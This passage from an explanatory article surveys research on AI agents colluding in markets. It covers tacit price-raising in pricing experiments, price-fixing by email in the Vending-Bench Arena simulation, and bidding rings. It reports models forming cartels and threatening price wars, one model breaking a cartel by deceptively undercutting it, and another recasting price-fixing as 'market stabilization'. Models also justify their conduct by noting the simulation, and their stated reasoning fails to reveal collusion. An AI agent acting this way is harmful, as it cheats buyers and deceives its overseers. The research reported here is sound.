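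Language models also restrict competition when they choose quantities instead of prices. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 firms produced so little that average prices stayed 12% to 32% above the competitive level. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that could sell several goods divided the market between them.

### How easily high prices break down

Most of these experiments used two identical sellers, which real markets rarely have. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers, using a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

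| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one that considers only immediate profit | 10% |
| Two patient, but one can't see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Language model against Q-learning | 2–8% |
| Larger and smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Sellers still colluded when their models differed in size, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's prices. Collusion failed with five sellers, and groups of four took an average of 542 rounds to settle on a price, compared with 195 for pairs. This fits the theory that undercutting is more tempting when there are more rivals to take customers from. But many markets for specialised agents may have only two or three suppliers.

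GPT-5-mini set more extreme prices. Two patient sellers charged 57% more than the competitive price, well above even the monopoly price. If demand was the same as in Fish and colleagues' market, as the matching benchmark prices suggest, each seller earned about 24, which gives an index of only 14%, compared with about 90% for the DeepSeek pair. By the standard measure of surplus for this kind of demand, buyers lost about 60 a round and the two sellers together gained about 3. Sellers that are bad at collusion can therefore still do great harm to buyers and to welfare.

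The results also depend on the prompt. Keppo and colleagues' sellers priced competitively when both considered only immediate profit, but prices hardly changed when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 sellers to prefer earlier profits to later ones. The two results are compatible, because a seller can discount the future somewhat and still find undercutting unprofitable. In the code-review example, a seller would undercut only if it valued tomorrow's profit at little more than half of today's.

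Fish and colleagues also tested two sellers against each other, giving each a different one of the study's two main prompts. Both sellers still charged more than the competitive price, but the seller whose prompt was about undercutting earned more. Owners who experiment with prompts may therefore weaken collusion without meaning to.

Some evidence comes from real markets, though it concerns older pricing software. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it.

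### Price-fixing by email

Agents that can message each other sometimes collude openly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, runs a competition called Vending-Bench Arena, in which typically four agents operate rival vending machines at one location for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500, sets its own prices and can email the others.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted a price-fixing proposal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. The model also threatened a price war against agents that charged less than the agreed prices.

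According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), across five Arena runs Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

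In one run, Fable 5's reasoning ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Fable 5 formed cartels but still finished behind both other models in the Arena.

Many agreements didn't last. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then charged $2.14 itself. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to attract customers, who in this simulation almost always choose the cheapest option. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi.

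*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) classifies a larger sample of 2,583 emails from 20 Arena runs with 13 models. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 invited a rival to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. The agents' instructions neither encouraged nor forbade collusion. Less than 3% of the emails were collusive, but a single email can start a cartel that lasts for months.

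Li and colleagues counted proposals but didn't measure what they cost customers, so the harm could be large or small. Andon Labs also found that the models often recognised they were in a simulation and used this to justify their behaviour, so they might act differently with real customers.

### Traders that hold back

Financial traders can collude by trading less than they would if they competed. *'Artificial stupidity' made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes simulations by the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji. Their trading programs learned by trial and error and couldn't communicate, yet they earned more than competing traders would.

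They did so in two ways. In some simulations, the traders were cautious until a large price swing set off aggressive trading. The threat of this punishment discouraged any one trader from being greedy. In others, traders that lost money on a bold trade through bad luck stopped making such trades, even when they would have been profitable on average. When all the traders held back like this, they all made more money. Dou and his colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". Since it involves no punishment, it isn't collusion in the strict sense, and it resembles the trap in which Q-learning investors kept withdrawing from a healthy fund.

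Either way, prices become less accurate. Hadfield and Koh note that the simulations used a variant of a model by the economist Albert Kyle. In the textbook version, *n* traders know an asset's true value, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of all orders. The price reflects *n*/(*n* + 1) of the variance in the asset's value if the traders compete, but only half if they act as a single trader.

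With ten traders, full collusion would thus reduce the share from 91% to 50%. The market would also become less liquid. An order of a given size would move the price 1.7 times as much as when the ten compete, because an order's effect on the price is proportional to √*n*/(*n* + 1). These figures come from the textbook extreme, not from the simulations.

### Rings in second-price auctions

In a second-price auction, an agent acting alone has no reason to bid dishonestly, but a group can easily lower the price by colluding. Suppose three companies' agents value a model slot at $100, $90 and $30. If all three bid honestly, the first agent wins and pays $90. If the first two form a bidding ring and the second bids nothing, the first wins for $30, and the two can share the $60 they save.

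The second agent can't profit by breaking the agreement, because to win it would have to outbid the first agent's $100 and then pay $100 for a slot worth $90 to it. In a first-price auction, the ring would save money only if the first agent bid far below $100, perhaps $31. The second agent could then bid $32 and make a $58 profit. The second-price rule, which makes honest bidding safe, therefore also makes a ring more stable. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments have a similar weakness.

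The ring's $60 saving is a transfer, so this ring causes no loss of welfare. But if the agents took turns winning, the slot would go to the $90 agent half the time, reducing welfare by an average of $5 per auction. The auctioneer can reduce the ring's saving to $20 by setting a minimum price of $70, but the slot will then go unused whenever no agent values it at $70 or more.

AI agents can also collude in first-price auctions. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. The auctioneer received only about 77% of the item's value when the agents were told in their prompts that lower bids mean higher profits, and about 99% when they were told that higher bids win more often. Welfare was the same in both cases because it didn't matter which agent won.

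### Countermeasures and their costs

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues did this, GPT-5-mini's average price fell to 1.04, barely above the cost of 1 and 29% below the competitive level. Buyers would benefit, but each seller would earn only about a tenth of its competitive profit, again assuming the same demand as in Fish and colleagues' market. Few owners would choose this instruction, and outsiders could not easily check whether a seller had used it.

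Auditors also can't rely on asking a model whether it would collude. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude, and it said no, although agents running on GPT-4 had colluded in their experiment. Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive* and concluded that reading the agents' reasoning can't be the only safeguard. In their tests, how collusively a model behaved didn't correlate with how faithfully it explained its decisions.

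Hiding prices from rivals makes undercutting harder to detect and punish. When Keppo and colleagues hid one seller's past prices from the other, prices fell from 22% above the competitive price to 7% above it. But buyers need to see prices to shop around, and a seller's agent could pose as a buyer to see a rival's prices.

Mixing different kinds of algorithm also kept prices only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. Such a mix is difficult for a platform to achieve because each seller wants the most profitable software it can get, and a smaller version of the same model isn't different enough.

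Some algorithms collude because they stopped experimenting too early. Hadfield and Koh point to research in which forcing such algorithms to explore moved prices towards the competitive level, though the agents must then sometimes take actions they expect to be worse. Forced exploration would do less against sellers that have tried undercutting and correctly expect to be punished for it.

### When one company owns the fleet

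If a fleet sells to outsiders, its owner will want the agents to coordinate their prices, as any company does with its own products. In a market inside the fleet, the agents may gain from colluding, but the owner has nothing to gain from it.

Suppose the two code-review agents and all their customers belong to one company. Raising the price from $6 to $8 adds $8 a day to the two sellers' combined balance but costs the company $20 in useful reviews that no longer happen. The agents have a reason to do this if the owner scores, copies or trains them according to their own balances, but not if they work for the company's total result. The vending-machine agents began to fix prices after being told only to run a profitable business.

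The owner can read the agents' messages, but this won't detect tacit collusion, which happens without any. It is more reliable to reward agents for the results of the whole fleet, as Long and colleagues did when they trained supply-chain agents on the cost of the entire chain. The owner can also set the internal price itself. If it knows that a review costs $2 and charges $2, customers will order every review worth more than that. The company is then $16 a day better off than at the competitive price of $6, and $36 a day better off than at the collusive price of $8.
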